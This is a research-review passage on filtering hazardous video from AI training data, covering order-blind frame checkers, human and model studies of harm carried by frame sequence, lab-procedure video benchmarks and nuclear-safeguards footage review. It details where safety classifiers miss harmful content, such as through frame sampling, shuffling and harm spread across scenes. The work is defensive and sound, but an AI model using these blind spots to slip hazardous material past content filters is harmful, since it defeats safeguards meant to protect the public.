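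The false-positive rate on real data could also be lower than 9.8%. The team included the harmless sets to check for over-flagging, so some may be harder to classify than the average web page. The text blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues likewise flagged a far larger share of its harmless test items than of ordinary pretraining documents. Developers of newer moderation models are paying more attention to over-flagging. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Nvidia model that judges images and text together. Its developers included harmless documents in the training data and tested how often the model flags benign material.

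If 1 image set in 10,000 is harmful, a filter with MiShield's recall can wrongly flag no more than about 1 harmless set in 11,000 if half of its flags are to be correct. A test with 287 harmless sets is too small to establish a rate that low. Even a filter that made no errors on all 287 could have a true false-positive rate of 1%, because the statistical "rule of three" puts the upper limit at about 3 divided by the number of trials. To show a rate as low as 1 in 11,000, a developer would need to test about 33,000 harmless sets from the corpus the filter will clean, without a single false alarm.

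## Can checking frames one by one detect harm that lies in their order?

A checker that scores every frame separately can't distinguish a video from a shuffled copy of it, however accurate the scores are. This limitation matters for at least some short videos. In one study, people usually blocked clips that a frame checker had passed, but rarely blocked the same clips when the frames were shuffled. Models that process the frames in sequence can do better than frame checkers, but they fell short of people in the available tests.

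### Why a shuffled copy gets the same verdict

Most publicly documented tools for moderating generated videos come from image moderation. They score individual frames and block the video if any score is above a threshold. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, prove that if a checker of this kind scores every frame, it gives the same result whatever order the frames are in.

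Call the video V and its frames f₁, f₂, …, f_T, and let s(f) be the score the checker gives a frame. The checker blocks the video if

b(V) = max[s(f₁), s(f₂), …, s(f_T)] > τ

where τ is the threshold. A shuffled copy, V′, contains exactly the same frames, so the checker gets the same list of scores in a different order. The largest number in a list doesn't depend on the order of the list. Therefore b(V′) = b(V), and the checker gives both videos the same verdict at every threshold.

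Some more elaborate checkers have the same weakness. They convert each frame into a list of numbers called features, combine the features of all the frames, and calculate one score from the result:

g(V) = Φ(ψ(f₁) ⊕ ψ(f₂) ⊕ … ⊕ ψ(f_T))

Here ψ converts each frame into features, ⊕ combines the features, and Φ computes a score from the result. Suppose ⊕ is symmetric, meaning that it gives the same result in any order, as adding and averaging do. Then V and V′ have the same combined features, so Φ must give them the same score, even if Φ is a huge neural network.

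Suppose a video is harmful only when its frames are in the right order. In the film-developing example, a video that shows the developer first would teach the process, but a copy rearranged to show the fixer first would not. Either kind of checker will delete both videos or keep both, whatever its threshold. In the bottles-and-timers example, a filter could have given every picture a code number and looked up the total, but that fails here because the total is the same in every order.

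The proof is about telling two videos apart, but a checker can still catch the harmful one by blocking both. Blocking both has no downside if nobody publishes the shuffled copy. The downside is greater when harmless videos contain nearly the same frames in a different order. For example, a video of someone taking a bicycle apart, played backwards, looks much like a video of someone putting it together.

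The proof doesn't cover encoders (the parts of a model that convert video into features) that also record each frame's position, because shuffling the frames then changes what they calculate. But a model with such an encoder can still behave as if order didn't matter. Cao and colleagues tested X-CLIP, which scores how well a video matches a text description, on 168 real clips of human actions. They shuffled each clip eight times, and the average score changed only from 0.2429 to 0.2430. The test may have been too easy to reveal much, because an action is usually still recognisable when its frames are shuffled.

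### Missed frames and harm in no frame

To save computation, a checker may score only some of the frames. Cao and colleagues studied one that scores eight of a clip's 97 frames. It can miss harm because the harmful frame wasn't among the eight, which has nothing to do with order. The proof doesn't strictly cover this checker, because shuffling the frames can change which eight it scores.

The team used an open video generator to make 1,968 clips on themes from a safety benchmark. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then read eight sampled frames from each clip in order and rated how harmful the clip was as a whole. It found harm in 107 clips whose eight sampled frames had all passed the frame checker. The team regenerated those clips exactly and scored all 97 frames of each. In 35 clips, about a third, at least one unsampled frame scored above the threshold, while every frame passed in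 the other 72.

Of those 72 clips, 70 showed a sequential action in which each stage looks innocent. Almost none came from the benchmark's other theme, harmless things that become harmful when a viewer connects them.

"Every frame passed" means only that one classifier passed every frame at one threshold. The team set that threshold using 30 harmless clips, and different samples of those clips would have put it anywhere from 0.28 to 0.88. A better image classifier would also have caught more. When the team showed Qwen2.5-VL the frames of 29 similar clips one at a time, it flagged 24% of the clips. If the same share held for the 72, a better frame checker would recover about 17 more, for a total of 52 out of 107. About half of the missed clips would still go undetected, though this estimate is rough because the 29 clips came mostly from a different batch.

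Scoring more frames can also increase false positives. The highest of 97 frame scores is at least as high as the highest of any eight of them, so at the same threshold, a checker that scores every frame will flag at least as many harmless clips as one that scores only eight.

Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, give a limit on what sampling can catch. If a checker samples *k* of a video's *N* frames and the harmful part lasts *d* frames, the chance of sampling any of it is at most *kd*/*N*. For example, if an 18-minute lesson on developing film shows the label with the dilution for five seconds, a checker that samples 32 evenly spaced frames has at most a 15% chance of seeing the label.

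The same study measured how much denser sampling helps. It used 599 five-second videos that a generator released in pieces, and a checker stopped each video as soon as it flagged something. The team counted how many harmful frames, out of 81, a viewer would have seen by then.

| Checker | Average number of harmful frames shown |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3 |
| Image checker, 1 frame per second | 14.2 |
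| Image checker, all 16 frames per second | 9.4 |
| Video model that reads each piece as a clip | 0.9 |

Checking every frame instead of one per second prevented about five harmful frames, and switching to the video model prevented more than eight others. The video model had an advantage because it had helped to define which frames counted as harmful, but the ranking stayed the same when an independent model relabelled the footage. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from using the order of the frames. The video model may have been better at recognising what was in them, and the study didn't test it on shuffled pieces. All the checkers struggled most with harmful sequential actions.

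### What people blocked

A judge model could be wrong about which clips are harmful, so Cao and colleagues also had people rate clips. They recruited 110 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks, and split them into groups of 22 that each saw only one kind of presentation. The participants rated 61 clips that the sampled frame checker had passed and the judge had rated harmful, mixed with 64 harmless clips from the same generator. They rated harm from 0 to 100, and the team counted any rating above 50 as a block.

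| What participants saw | Harmful clips blocked | Harmless clips blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Video in order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight still frames | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Reversed video | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| A single frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

The reversed videos are the best evidence that the harm lay in the order itself. Shuffling a four-second video makes it flicker so badly that viewers may not be able to tell what is happening, which could explain why they blocked it less often. But the reversed video is as smooth as the original, and people blocked it even less often than the shuffled one.

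The single-frame result is weaker. Participants answered a question with the same wording as the judge's prompt, which for sequential actions described something unsafe "that emerges only from the SEQUENCE of frames", so a careful participant looking at one frame could hardly give it a high rating. Each person in this group also saw only one of a clip's 97 frames, which may not have been the most revealing one. They blocked 5.4% of frames from clips in which every frame had passed the checker, about the same as for harmless clips, and 13.7% of frames from clips where the checker had missed a suspicious frame.

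Eight still frames were nearly as effective as the full video, so most of the harm in these clips did not depend on continuous movement. This matters for scanned manuals and illustrated web pages, which can preserve a sequence of stills but not the motion between them. It is also encouraging for filtering, because a model might need only a few well-chosen frames in order.

All these percentages describe clips that the team selected because the frame checker passed them and the judge did not. They show that harm can lie in the order of the frames, but not how common such harm is among videos in general.

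### Testing a detector that reads order

If the harm lies in the order of the frames, a detector that reads them in sequence should score the original clip higher than its shuffled copy. Cao and colleagues measured this with the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen ordered clip higher than a randomly chosen shuffled one, counting a tie as half. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

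The judge model reached 0.74, and the human ratings reached 0.84. Checking every frame separately gives exactly 0.5. This follows from the proof, without an experiment, because the ordered and shuffled clips have identical scores.

The judge's result is partly circular, because the team used the judge's ratings to choose the harmful clips. If those ratings contained a lot of random error, some clips would have entered the test only because they happened to get a high rating in their original order. Their shuffled copies would score lower on average, even if order had no effect on the judge's ratings.

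Two other findings suggest that the judge did respond to order. When it rated an ordered clip harmful, a majority of participants blocked that clip 87% of the time, so most of its choices weren't random errors. Its average rating also fell further when the team reversed the clips (from 0.68 to 0.40) than when they shuffled them (to 0.51). The human results had the same pattern, which random error wouldn't explain.

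Still, the judge was much less sensitive to order than people were. It rated 54% of the shuffled clips harmful, whereas a majority of participants blocked only 11% of them. For a filter, false positives on ordinary harmless videos matter more. The judge flagged none of the 64 in the study, but by the rule of three, its true false-positive rate could be almost 5%, which would be far too high for a corpus in which harmful videos are rare.

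A developer could reduce the computation such a model needs by using a simpler one to choose which clips it checks. Cao, Ding and colleagues tried this with their generated videos. The video model then had to process only 5.3 frames of the average harmless video, down from 80.1, but viewers saw 2.4 harmful frames instead of 0.9. The team had trained the simpler model to respond to order, but a version that ignored order worked just as well. This makes sense because the simpler model only has to select clips for the video model to check. However, it used the generator's internal calculations, so a filter for existing videos would need some other signal that takes little computation to obtain.

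### Harm spread across separate scenes

The clips so far lasted about four or five seconds and mostly showed one continuous action. Harm can also depend on how separate scenes relate to each other. *Distributed Implicit Harm* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset of videos in which every scene is harmless by itself but the whole video is harmful. In a study with 20 participants, one group saw the full videos and judged 96% of them harmful. When a second group saw the separate scenes, the figure was 2.5%.

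The team also collected 128 real examples from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, along with 122 harmless videos on related topics. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 33% of the harmful ones with a plain moderation prompt and 35% with a list of the harm categories. GPT-5.4 caught 13% and 19%, respectively. Both models rarely flagged the harmless videos. These scores are much lower than the same models scored on the image sets of Lv and colleagues, but the marking was also stricter, since a model got credit only if it flagged the video and gave the right reason.

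On the artificial videos, accuracy rose sharply up to eight frames, but increasing the number from eight to 64 changed it by no more than 1.7 percentage points for any of the three models tested. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models already had the information they needed but failed to connect it. Further training on examples with explanations raised detection by more than 60 points in the strongest open model the team trained, without increasing false alarms. The weakness may therefore come mostly from what the models were trained on.

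This study tested whether models could combine scenes, which doesn't always require knowing their order. Nobody in it watched the complete videos with their scenes rearranged, so it doesn't show how many would have become harmless.

### Safety judgements on real footage

Two other studies used real recordings of accidents and other dangers. *RiskCueBench* (Luo, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,648 videos of protests, car crashes, arson and cruise-ship collisions, including similar scenes that ended safely. Models saw only the part before anything went wrong and had to say whether the situation was risky. The team then shuffled the frames, swapped the two halves of the video or played it in reverse.

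The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. The last row is for a program that ignores the video and always answers "risky".

| | Car crash | Protest | Arson | Cruise ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Shuffled | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Halves swapped | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Reversed | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Always "risky" | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

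Rearranging the video changed the scores by only about 1 to 3 points, which Luo and colleagues take as evidence that the models lack genuine temporal reasoning. But the models scored no better than the program that always answers "risky", so they had little ability for the rearrangement to disrupt. The best model in the study, Gemini 3 Flash, scored between 0.62 and 0.69, while people scored between 0.96 and 0.98.

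The task may not have required much attention to order either. On average, models did about as well with only the last frame before the incident as with the whole video. If a single frame contains most of the useful evidence, shuffling the frames can't lower performance much. The study doesn't report how well people did with shuffled videos or with the last frame alone. Those results would have shown whether order was necessary.

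At one frame per second, many of the car-crash clips also contained only one to four frames, so there was little to shuffle. The team repeated the car-crash test at ten frames per second and again found that shuffling had almost no effect, so sparse sampling can't be the whole explanation.

Newer and stronger models did better in a test of timing. In *Same Clip, Different Moment*, Vasileva (2026) gave six leading models 925 real dashcam and everyday clips and asked them to rate the danger at different moments. Three people rated a sample of the same footage. The main measure, a version of AUC, compares two moments in one clip, one second before the danger begins and half a second after. A rater scores 1 for a clip if the later moment gets the higher risk rating, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise.

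The three human raters averaged 0.73, and every model scored lower. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon trailed by 0.06, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro by 0.14, and GLM-5.3-Flash and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL by 0.18. The two best models did about as well as the least accurate rater, so their gap from the human average is small and depends heavily on who the raters were.

Claude Opus 5.5 warned too early and Nemotron too rarely. One second before the danger began, Claude was warning in 57% of clips, compared with 25% for people. Half a second before the accident, Nemotron warned in only 19% of clips, compared with 84% for people. Vasileva also used a video editor to erase the road user who caused the accident. This reduced warnings just before impact by 16 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, so the models were responding at least partly to the hazard itself.

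This study kept all the frames in their original order, so it tested whether models notice a change at the right time, not whether they would notice shuffled frames. Timing also matters less for a training-data filter than for a driver, because the filter can process the entire recording before deciding. A late warning matters only if the filter has to locate the exact part to delete.

### When a shuffled lesson is still a lesson

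None of these tests involved instructions for making weapons. Most of the footage showed accidents, violence or other events that are harmful to watch or dangerous to the people in them. The hazard of a recorded procedure depends on what a viewer could do afterwards, and the recording may last many minutes and include quantities and waiting times.

This difference weakens the proof's assumption that the shuffled copy is harmless. A persistent reader could put the shuffled film-developing steps back in order, and a model trained on a shuffled lesson might do the same or learn the order from another source. If so, the shuffled copy is nearly as useful as the original, and a filter should classify both the same way. Ignoring order is a more serious flaw when the correct order is hard to guess.

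For instructions, the two kinds of order-blind checker also differ in a way the proof doesn't show. A checker that takes the highest frame score will pass the whole lesson if every frame looks innocent. A checker that combines features from all the frames can still flag the lesson for containing all the necessary steps, as a sum of scores can. It would also flag a video that shows those steps in an order that doesn't work, but a developer may accept a few such false positives.

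## Can current models follow a laboratory procedure shown on video?

Models tested in 2026 could often identify what a person in a chemistry video was doing. But they were poor at naming the equipment, and most failed to track the order of the steps in clips only 50 seconds long. This limits how much a filter can gain from judging a whole video at once, because a model that can't identify the procedure has little basis for deciding whether it is dangerous. But the strongest models did much better than the average, and written descriptions of the footage helped a great deal.

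### A chemistry test written by experts

The most relevant test is *BEAKER* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a robotics study of whether vision-language models understand chemistry experiments well enough to run an automated laboratory. Ten chemists, each paired with a specialist in AI for robots, wrote 1,500 questions about photographs and videos of real laboratory work. Other pairs tried to answer them without seeing the solutions, and the team discarded a third of the questions, including those anyone could answer from an obvious visual clue. Nobody used AI to write the questions or answers.

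Of the remaining 1,000 questions, 600 are about single images and 400 about videos. The short videos are four-second clips filmed from the worker's point of view. The long ones average about nine minutes and come from the Journal of Visualized Experiments, which publishes filmed research methods. The mid-length ones are 50-second segments of such recordings. Models received 8, 32 or 128 still frames, depending on the video's length, and no sound.

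Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 28 models, with 59 out of 100 overall. Three chemists who hadn't helped build the test averaged 93. But a quarter of the overall score is for skills that only a robot needs, such as marking the exact spot to grip or plotting a path for its arm, and most models were very bad at these. Without that quarter, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview would lead with about 68, compared with 95 for the chemists.

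Models did relatively well at recognising what was happening in a short clip, averaging 66%. On the long videos, where they had to fill in technical terms, the best model got 68% right, compared with 96% for the chemists. In one example, GPT-5.4 followed the general course of an experiment but named a broad biological mechanism where the question called for particular components. Such an answer might be enough to show that a video depicts a laboratory procedure, but it wouldn't distinguish a hazardous protocol from a harmless one that differs in a single ingredient.

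A developer also can't assume that a chemistry model would work better for judging. The two models specialised in chemistry scored lowest, at 28 and 30. Lin and colleagues think this is partly because such models are trained mainly on molecular structures and chemical texts, which are very different from videos of lab work.

### Losing track of the steps

Lin and colleagues also asked about the order of events. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

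| | Short clips | Mid-length clips | Long videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 28 models | 69% | 37% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 97% | 74% | 87% |
| Grok 4.20, reasoning version | 79% | 84% | 87% |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning version | 63% | 48% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84% | 44% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 32% | 80% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 86% across the three lengths, not far below the chemists' 95%. Most models did worst on the mid-length clips. The team attributes this to the fact that a 50-second clip has several steps that run into one another, while a four-second clip contains so little that a few visual clues are enough to predict what comes next, and a long recording has obvious milestones, such as a change of apparatus.

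These percentages are rough because there are only 50 ordering questions about mid-length clips and 30 about long videos. A score of 48% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 points. But on the mid-length clips, the version of Grok 4.20 built to reason scored 36 points higher than the other version, even though the prompts told every model to answer without reasoning. The two versions may differ in other ways, but a filter that lets its model reason before deciding would probably beat the averages in the table.

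Knowing about an experiment and following its order also seem to be separate skills. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67% on the fill-in questions about long videos, the second-best result, but only 37% on ordering events in long videos. It may have recognised the experiments from a few frames and supplied the rest from general knowledge.

Showing more frames to Qwen3.5-397B, the only model tested this way, didn't reliably improve its ordering score. On mid-length clips it scored 54% with 16 frames, 48% with 32 and 52% with 48. On long videos its score rose from 67% to 73% as the number of frames tripled, but that is a difference of two questions.

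### The value of a written description

Captions written by the chemists helped far more than extra frames. Three models scored between 44% and 48% on ordering the mid-length clips without captions, and between 92% and 96% with them.

Lin and colleagues conclude that models can order steps once someone has described them, and that the hard part is extracting the steps from the frames. But the captions may have made the task too easy, since a caption that describes the steps in sequence already contains the answer. The chemists also had a transcript of the narration when they wrote the captions, so the captions could include facts that no frame shows.

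This mostly helps a filter, because many instructional videos have narration that software can transcribe. A transcript is cruder than an expert's caption, but it often names the materials and follows the order of the work. Silent footage is harder to filter, because a second model could write the description but would have the same trouble identifying the steps.

A video that the filter misses because it is too confusing could still do harm if it stays in the training data. Models at the time may also, to some extent, find it too confusing to learn from, but developers can reuse a dataset for years, and a later model may be able to follow it. The gap between the two versions of Grok also suggests that one model's failure is a poor guide to what another can do.

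### Equipment that models don't recognise

Models were also bad at recognising equipment and reagents, averaging 40% on 60 multiple-choice questions where guessing would give about 30%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 67%, and the chemists scored 97%. Average scores were nearly as low on questions about safe and correct practice and about the state of a material, such as whether a solid has formed in a liquid.

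This is a problem for image-level classifiers too. In the earlier example, a document with a picture of a centrifuge had a 0.15% chance of being hazardous, assuming the detector made no mistakes. If the detector recognises only two-thirds of centrifuges and wrongly reports a centrifuge in 0.2% of harmless documents, the chance that a document it flags is hazardous falls to 0.06%.

The average of 40% probably exaggerates the difficulty for a filter, because the reviewers removed easy questions and a filter seldom needs to tell one kind of glassware from another. Lin and colleagues also didn't test newer models such as Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol.

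### Research videos and specialist knowledge

*SciVideoBench* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, used the same journal's videos but required more specialist knowledge. It has 1,000 questions, each with ten options, about 241 research videos averaging about eight minutes. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64% and the best open model 39%. Graduate students in its four broad disciplines, answering without reference material, scored 17%.

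These results don't mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro follows laboratory videos better than people do. The questions require research-level knowledge of more than 25 subjects, which few students could have. Gemini 2.5 Pro also drafted the questions, which may have given it an advantage, although human experts checked and corrected them.

Deng and colleagues examined the wrong answers of two other Gemini models and found that 71% involved misreading what the video showed, while 49% involved a lack of specialist knowledge (many answers had several faults). As in BEAKER, misreading the visual material was a bigger problem than lacking knowledge.

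Gemini 2.5 Pro had even more trouble with quantities. It scored 70% on questions about concepts but 51% on those that required a calculation from numbers in the video. When a video gave an important mass or temperature only in the narration, the experts helped the model by printing it onto the frames. A filter that looked only at the original frames would miss such details. Adding the soundtrack raised the model's overall score by only 2.7 points, but the gain might have been larger if the spoken numbers hadn't already been on screen.

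ExpVid, another 2025 benchmark of real experiment videos, is much larger, with about 7,800 questions. According to Lin and colleagues, it covers laboratory knowledge, operations and reasoning, and relies only partly on human experts to write the questions and answers.

### When the frames don't show what came first

Sometimes the frames don't show the order of events, so no model could work it out. For example, if a lamp is off and a notebook is closed in one frame, and the lamp is on and the notebook is open in the next, nobody can tell which changed first. *EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise such cases.

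The team took 579 episodes from real videos of people handling objects. Each one comes with a question about which of two actions came first and four selections of frames:

| Selection | Frames | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 4 | The start, the end and the moments that settle the order |
| Unclear | 4 | Only moments near the start and end |
| Unclear, plus the missing moments | 6 | Usually enough to settle the order |
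| Unclear, plus more of the start and end | 6 | Usually still not enough |

Models were told to answer "unclear" unless the images established the order. Each selection of frames that established the order was paired with one of the same size that didn't, so a model couldn't succeed by being more cautious whenever it had fewer frames. Claude drafted the questions, the selections and the labels for what each selection established. At least two people then checked every item and corrected it where necessary. According to the final labels, about half of the 2,316 selections didn't establish the order.

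| Model | Correct order when the frames show it | Correct "unclear" when they don't |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V4.7 (open) | 94% | 22% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (open) | 89% | 33% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking (open) | 93% | 68% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning (open) | 95% | 83% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (closed) | 97% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (closed) | 92% | 97% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (closed) | 98% | 97% |

The best open models ordered events about as well as the closed ones, but none correctly withheld an answer more than 83% of the time. Of the twelve open models that ran without a reasoning step, ten correctly withheld an answer less than half the time. They mostly withheld an answer when the frames showed neither action. When one action was visible, most said which came first, often even after correctly reporting in a separate test that the other action was missing. Reasoning made the models better at judging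 whether the evidence was sufficient, rather than just more cautious.

Feng and colleagues chose the frames deliberately, so their study doesn't show how often ordinary sampling leaves the order unclear. Ordinary sampling could easily do so in a laboratory video. Frames are about four seconds apart when 128 are taken from a nine-minute recording, which is long enough to miss someone adding a reagent, and about 34 seconds apart when 32 are taken from an 18-minute lesson.

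When a model correctly answers "unclear", a filter can take a second look at the frames in between. Leading closed models already seem reliable enough for this, at least with everyday actions. Most open models would more often give the filter a confident but unsupported answer.

### What models expect to see

A model that can't tell the order of events in a video may fall back on the order in which they normally happen. In *What Happens When*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a campfire video. GPT-4o correctly reported that someone arranged the stones and pine needles, lit the needles and ended up with ashes. When the team swapped the first and last parts of the video, the model gave the same answer.

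This test used two collections of instructional videos and covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models put all the events in the right order for 25% to 41% of the original videos, but for less than 3% of the rearranged ones. In 78% to 93% of the cases where a model was right about the original and wrong about the rearranged version, it gave the same order for both.

Those models date from 2024, but *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) found the same habit in several later ones. The researchers ran 12 models on some or all of the five groups of tests in their benchmark, REVEAL. In one test, they rearranged the steps of cooking videos and asked about the new order. People answered 95% of the questions correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 69%, and the other five models answered between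 14% and 25%. The team also tried blank and unrelated videos. Across all three conditions, 56% to 70% of each model's errors matched the recipe's usual order, compared with 3% of people's errors.

Models also missed most edits to a video's timeline. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91% of visual alterations, such as an inserted object or a changed colour, but only 31% of shuffles, mixed scenes and cuts of several seconds. No other model detected more than 16% of these timeline edits, whereas people detected 97%. When the team removed an entire action, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the remaining sequence from four options 70% of the time, but wrote a summary free of invented content only 38% of the time.

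A model used as a filter may still classify a hazardous lesson correctly if it fills in a missing step that everybody knows, since the rest of the lesson is nearly complete. Filling in the usual steps does more harm when a hazardous procedure differs from a common harmless one by only one changed or reordered step. A model that describes the harmless version would let the hazardous one through.

Text accompanying a video can also mislead a model. Sethuraman and colleagues paired videos with false statements from a supposed video expert. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 79% of the statements, but each of the ten other models rejected fewer than half. Although the study didn't test titles or captions, a filter that reads an uploader's description should probably check it against the footage.

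In another test in the same study, the team cut each frame into narrow strips and showed different strips in successive frames, so no frame contained the whole picture. On questions about time, people kept 97% of their correct answers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 74% to 8%. Placing the same incomplete frames side by side in one image restored most of the models' lost accuracy, so they could combine the pieces much better in space than over time. Some models received too few frames to include all the strips, but that probably doesn't explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's result, because its frame rate was high.

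### Two explanations for good scores on shuffled videos

Many models answer questions about a video almost as well when its frames are shuffled. Luo and colleagues' risk test was one example, and Ahn and colleagues found the same on several established benchmarks. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video—Language Models About Time?* (Sadhu and Cooper, 2026) compared ordered with shuffled frames in 41 evaluations of open models, and 38 of the results were statistically consistent with no difference. But each test had only 105 to 306 questions, so it could have missed a modest effect.

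One explanation for a good score on shuffled frames is that the models can't detect order and register only which things appear. The other is that they can work out the order from the pictures, since a cake starts as batter and a half-empty bottle was probably full earlier. Sadhu and Cooper point out that physical states can reveal the sequence even after shuffling. They also note that some questions don't depend on order, and a good score on those supports neither explanation.

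The difference matters to a developer considering shuffling suspicious videos instead of deleting them. If models couldn't detect order, they might learn the separate steps from any version of the video but never the sequence. But shuffling doesn't make a hazardous procedure safe if models can recover the order from the content.

*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 600 pairs of short videos that show the same objects and setting but differ in timing, such as someone shaking a cup or holding it still, so the content doesn't help a model tell them apart. Each pair comes with two questions whose answers differ between the videos, and a model gets credit only if it answers both questions correctly for both videos. People succeeded on 98% of the pairs, Gemini 3 Pro on 48% and GPT-5 on 46%. Guessing would succeed on 6%.

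Shuffling the frames lowered GPT-5's score to 3%. Its accuracy on individual questions fell from 77% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. GPT-5 therefore did use the order of the frames, though much less well than people did. Sampling five frames per second instead of one raised Gemini 3 Pro's score to 56%, but sampling ten brought it back down to 50%. These models are from 2025, and EvOrderBench's results for closed models suggest that newer ones may do better.

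Both models did worst on pairs testing how an action unfolds, such as whether it is fast or slow, gentle or forceful. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37% on these pairs and GPT-5 scored 32%. Footage of someone turning a developing tank conveys tacit knowledge of this kind that a photograph does not, so a filter may be unable to assess some of what a person could learn from a video.

There is also good evidence that the content of frames can reveal their order. In Feng and colleagues' test, open models often named an order that the frames didn't establish. When answers that merely favoured one letter were excluded, these guesses matched the true order 58% to 84% of the time, depending on the model. Without the frames, the models did no better than a coin toss, so the frames must have contained the clues.

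The campfire example also fits this explanation. GPT-4o gave the order that works for building a fire instead of the order in the video, which is an error only because the test is about what the video shows. The model could follow an unfamiliar order when nothing suggested a usual one. When Ahn and colleagues joined four unrelated clips, GPT-4o listed them all correctly 80% of the time, close to the 85% for people. With eight clips, it fell to 52%, while people still scored 80%.

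Leading models can use the order of frames but often do so badly, and they compensate with what they know or can infer. Shuffling the frames is therefore a poor safeguard. Researchers, including Sadhu and Cooper, often train video models by having them put shuffled frames back in order.

Shuffling the pictures hides the order of steps better for some procedures than for others. Pictures of a campfire are easier to put back in order because the process is familiar and each stage looks different. In film developing, the three liquids look alike, so it is hard to tell from the pictures which was used first unless a label or caption names them. An obscure laboratory procedure could be more like film developing, and it is also the kind of procedure a model developer would most want to keep out of the training data.

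In all of the tests above, models answered questions about a video they were given. That is close to what a filter does, but it is only indirect evidence of what a model would learn from training on the same video. A developer could measure this with a harmless procedure by training one model on ordered lessons in developing photographic film and another on shuffled copies, then asking both to write out the steps.

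## How do nuclear inspectors find the significant event in ordinary footage?

Nuclear inspectors regularly review footage in which nearly every frame is routine and the meaning of the others depends on their order. They find the important events by checking the footage against their knowledge of the site and a written account of what should have happened there. Software has made the search much faster, but inspectors still decide what an event means. A developer could copy some of the software for a training-data filter, but would have no similar written account to check the images against.

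### What one frame of a cask shows

The IAEA's *safeguards* are checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. According to *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019), inspectors try to detect the removal of material from declared sites, undeclared processing at those sites, and sites that a country hasn't declared. Cameras help mainly at declared sites, by showing whether anyone has reached or moved material without reporting it. The agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

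Much of the important footage shows *spent fuel*, the used fuel from a reactor. It cools in a pond, and operators later move it to dry storage in large shielded containers called casks. *Using Deep Machine Learning to Conduct Object-Based Identification and Motion Detection* (Cui, Gastelum and colleagues, 2018) reports that inspectors described these transfers as among the most time-consuming events to review. Moving one cask can take one to two weeks, while people, cranes and other containers cross the scene. The inspector has to follow the cask from one camera's view to the next, usually under time pressure.

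A single frame of a cask beside the pond is almost uninformative. The cask could be arriving empty, leaving full or waiting for a crane. The frames before and after it show which, and the operator's declaration shows whether the movement was supposed to happen. In this hypothetical example, the same frame could appear in all four rows:

| What the footage shows | What the operator declared | Result |
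|---|---|---|
| Three casks leave the pond and three reach the store | Three transfers | Consistent |
| Three casks leave and two reach the store | Three transfers | Needs an explanation |
| Three casks leave and three reach the store | Two transfers | Needs an explanation |
| One cask returns to the pond | No returns | Needs an explanation |

The third row is the most interesting because nothing in the footage looks wrong. Only the declaration makes it suspicious.

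Inspectors use other evidence alongside camera footage. Operators refuel CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, almost daily, so inspectors can't seal the reactor and check the seal a year later. Instead, as *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009) explains, instruments count the fuel bundles on their way to the spent-fuel pond, cameras watch the pond, and inspectors compare the operator's records with earlier reports to the IAEA. The agency also uses laboratory samples, satellite images and trade data, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

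### Scene changes and storyboards

The simplest review software uses *scene-change detection*, which compares successive images and flags those where the picture has changed. It uses very little context and doesn't recognise objects, so a worker walking past can trigger it as easily as a cask can. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, fewer than 1 in 10,000 images matter for safeguards, including those of expected operations as well as any irregular ones.

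Inspectors reduce the number of flags by marking *areas of interest*, the parts of the picture where they expect relevant activity, and ignoring changes elsewhere. This works well for regular operations, but irregular activity might happen outside those areas, so the method is weakest for the events inspectors most need to find.

The Joint Research Centre designed a tool called VideoZoom to avoid this problem. It detects changes anywhere in the picture, condenses them into summaries, and arranges these in time order like a storyboard. It has four layers of detail, and the last plays the original images. An inspector can skip a summary that is clearly routine or zoom in on one that isn't.

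With VideoZoom, the inspector still makes the judgement and can see the order of events, and the tool adds little viewing time. That seems a sensible compromise, given how well people in the study by Cao and colleagues judged short clips from eight still frames. A small detail could still be hidden in a summary, and an inspector who skips that summary will miss it.

### Finding the casks

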